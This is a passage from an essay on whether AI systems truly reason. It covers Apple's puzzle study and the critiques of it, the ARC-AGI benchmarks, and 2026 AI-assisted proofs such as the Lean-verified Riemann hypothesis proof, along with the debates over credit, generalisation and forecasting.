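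Two other results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it was well below its length limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same size.

The Guardian's report repeated the paper's phrase "complete accuracy collapse" and quoted Marcus, who called the findings "pretty devastating".

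### Which objections hold?

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the test failed to separate reasoning from writing out the answer, because a model had to list every move, and that some of the puzzles were impossible.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, and a model that failed to solve it had made no mistake. But Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had rarely met larger versions of this puzzle in training. That does not explain the failure with three pairs, because the three-pair version is the old puzzle of three jealous husbands and their wives with the characters renamed. If Claude had learned the old puzzle,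 it failed to transfer the solution to a new story, which is what critics mean by shallow.

The objection about typing holds only for the tallest towers. The table assumes ten word fragments per move. Its last column shows how often a model would succeed if it solved five-disc towers 95% of the time and was equally likely to make a mistake at every move.

| Discs | Moves | Word fragments needed to list them | Expected success |
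|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 |

The list of moves exceeds the limit only at 13 discs, but Claude's written reasoning hardly ever contained a correct solution for eight discs or more. Occasional slips explain part of the fall, since even a very careful solver would rarely complete the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs without a mistake. They do not explain a collapse at eight discs, so the models must also have made more errors per move, or stopped trying to solve the puzzle in full, as the number of discs grew.

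Slips would also explain why supplying the method did not help. The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, and a model that already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again. The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves. That would separate knowing the method from carrying it out. But a model could have memorised the program from the same textbooks, so a correct program would also be weak evidence of reasoning.

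Apple's experiment therefore showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by hand, but it did not show that they were unable to reason. It also had no human participants for comparison. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, though with some practice they would be less likely to fail on the 11-move river crossing.

### Puzzles with unknown rules

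Chollet's ARC-AGI, from 2019, is a better test of whether a system can handle something new. In each puzzle, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

For five years language models did badly on the ARC test, and making them larger helped little. Reasoning models then raised scores within months. OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024, while models that answer without written reasoning were still doing poorly in early 2026. This contrast supports Marcus's view of text prediction but counts against a wider claim about neural networks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released a harder version in 2025, and models had nearly mastered it a year later.

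ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the third version of the benchmark, released in March 2026, requires a system to adapt to interactive environments it has not seen before. The benchmark has 135 environments, built like small video games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports ARC Prize's results for two leading models of that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%.

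By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. This score is not comparable with those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because ARC Prize tested those models on games it keeps partly private, whereas anyone can study the public games while building a system. Newer models have also replaced both. Tycho still shows that a language model with the right program around it can work out how to play at least some of these games.

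In Tycho, the model can have a program written to predict what each action in the game will do. The system tests the program's predictions, then uses the program to plan. Vicarious's Breakout system needed a ready-made list of objects, whereas Tycho starts with a general language model and what appears on the screen.

### Three open problems

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a stronger test of reasoning than any puzzle, because nobody knew the answers. Lance Fortnow reported the first of three results in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

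According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time that grows at least like cⁿ, for some fixed c above 1. OpenAI's model refuted this with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. A Claude model at Anthropic separately found the core of a method that beats this bound, with no human input. In both cases the exponent grows more slowly than n, as it would in 2^√n. Many researchers had built results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have got this wrong.

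The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

extended to complex values of s. It says that wherever this function equals zero, apart from −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, the real part of s is ½. If so, the count of prime numbers up to any size stays as close to its expected value as it could. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean.

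In early December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. A square matrix of complex numbers always has at least one direction that it only scales. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space (the standard infinite-dimensional setting) at least maps some smaller, nonzero closed part of the space into itself. Claude's counterexample shows that the answer is no.

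### What a checked proof rules out

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof as a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list requires no judgement, so a computer can do it.

The remaining risk is that the computer checked the wrong thing. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers addressed this by taking a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted and using two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the result depends only on Lean's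 three standard axioms.

This rules out the explanations that undermined earlier tests. There was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. An open problem has no answer choices of the kind that gave BERT its cues, and a checker rejects a step that only looks like mathematics.

Luck is not a serious explanation either, because even a proof of only 1,000 steps, with ten plausible options at each, would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Lean only checks the sequences it is given, so something else has to propose a good one.

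A proof can pass checking and still recombine known methods. Alpöge wrote that the argument derives from one the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. A critic could call that sophisticated pattern matching, but by that standard so is most human mathematics.

A proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. In October OpenAI posted several hundred manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had given no failure rate. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. That rate is extraordinary for research problems, but it also means that someone relying on the model without a checker could not assume that a given answer was right.

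Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, was 265 pages long on 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". By that standard the work was unfinished, but this concerns what people had understood and is little evidence of how Claude found the argument.

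### Who did the reasoning?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, denied that AI alone had solved the problem. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave credit to a brilliant mathematician, to Lean, and to Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, which makes it possible to separate the contributions.

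| Contributor | What it did |
|---|---|
| Alpöge | Chose a way to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the matching case |
| Claude | Took the argument from there, with dozens of suggestions that astonished Alpöge, and worked with him on the Lean version |
| Mathlib | Supplied definitions and theorems that people had already proved |
| Lean | Checked every step |

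Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So Marcus is right that nobody just typed in the problem and received a proof, but his summary that the mathematician "drove" the process leaves out how much Claude contributed to the ideas. Marcus also called the proof hardly elegant because of its length. Three days later, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

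In 2018 Marcus proposed a hybrid in which rules would do the reasoning. In 2022 he still thought symbols were much better suited than networks to reasoning through complex situations. But in the Riemann proof, the network did much of the reasoning, and the symbolic program checked it. Marcus was right that the combination would be powerful and that formal verification would be one of its strengths, but he was wrong about which part would supply the ideas.

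His use of the word "neurosymbolic" has also widened. In early 2025 he counted DeepSeek's R1 as partly neurosymbolic because simple rules had scored its answers in training. But those rules do not run when R1 answers a question, and every deep network is trained with an explicit formula that scores its output. By May 2026 he was describing systems that use tools as the hybrids he had asked for. The term fits these systems much better, because a model that writes and runs a program combines a network with code, as Tycho does. But this does not support the charge that the network is shallow, because the network determines what goes into the program.

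The proof in the invariant subspace paper is even harder to credit to symbolic methods. It has a formal version, but mathematicians can read the five-page argument themselves, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

### Does the skill extend beyond proofs?

Marcus's strongest remaining argument is that these systems' success in mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. In October he wrote that OpenAI's model could be either a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain" with no wider use. In November he compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and led to little else.

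The comparison fits poorly in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software, summarises documents and answers questions about medicine. It fits better if Marcus means only the skill of finding proofs, since a program can check millions of practice proofs, but no program can check a negotiation or a business plan in the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, draws almost the same boundary. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", but he thinks this covers a great deal, including AI research itself. He and Marcus agree that checking matters but disagree about how much important work can be checked. The mathematician Kit Yates goes further than either in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*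 (2026). He expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a different objection in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but that an AI system's does not. A system may solve advanced mathematics problems but fail an elementary one, or answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

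Some of her examples are old, including the kiwi problem, which the March 2026 rerun casts doubt on, and GPT-4's much worse performance on programming problems published after its training data ended. Her argument about method does not depend on these examples. She points out that psychologists who study babies and animals design control experiments to find out why a subject succeeds, and that AI researchers seldom do. People who write tests for humans also assume that the test-taker has not memorised a large part of the internet.

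Models' ability is uneven even within mathematics. In August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers 2026). But he reasoned that models this fast would already have produced a flood of results if they were better than people at every part of mathematics. OpenAI posted its hundreds of manuscripts two months later, so his argument has lost some of its force. He had predicted that his remarks would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August.

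Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) describes more gradual progress. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of fractional solutions is. Since August, AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Neither people nor AI have settled whether ranks have an upper bound. This shows a limit on what AI has achieved so far, but not the kind of unevenness Mitchell describes, because people find the problem hard too.

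### Bets and forecasts

Marcus has been willing to bet on his views. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

One task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Marcus looks likely to lose on that task, because Alpöge and Claude had to do this for every published result they used that was not already in Mathlib. Other tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

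The bet has more than a year to run, and its terms still favour Marcus. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. If AI failed at those three, Marcus would win even if it did everything else on the list. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof could matter, because the judges would have to decide how much guidance counts as little involvement.

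Forecasters did worse than Marcus's critics might think, because hardly anyone expected progress this fast. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus still projected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it projected 2035. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof in the following 40 days at 0.05%.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had expected models to reach only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test that includes research-level mathematics problems.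 They had reached 94% by September.
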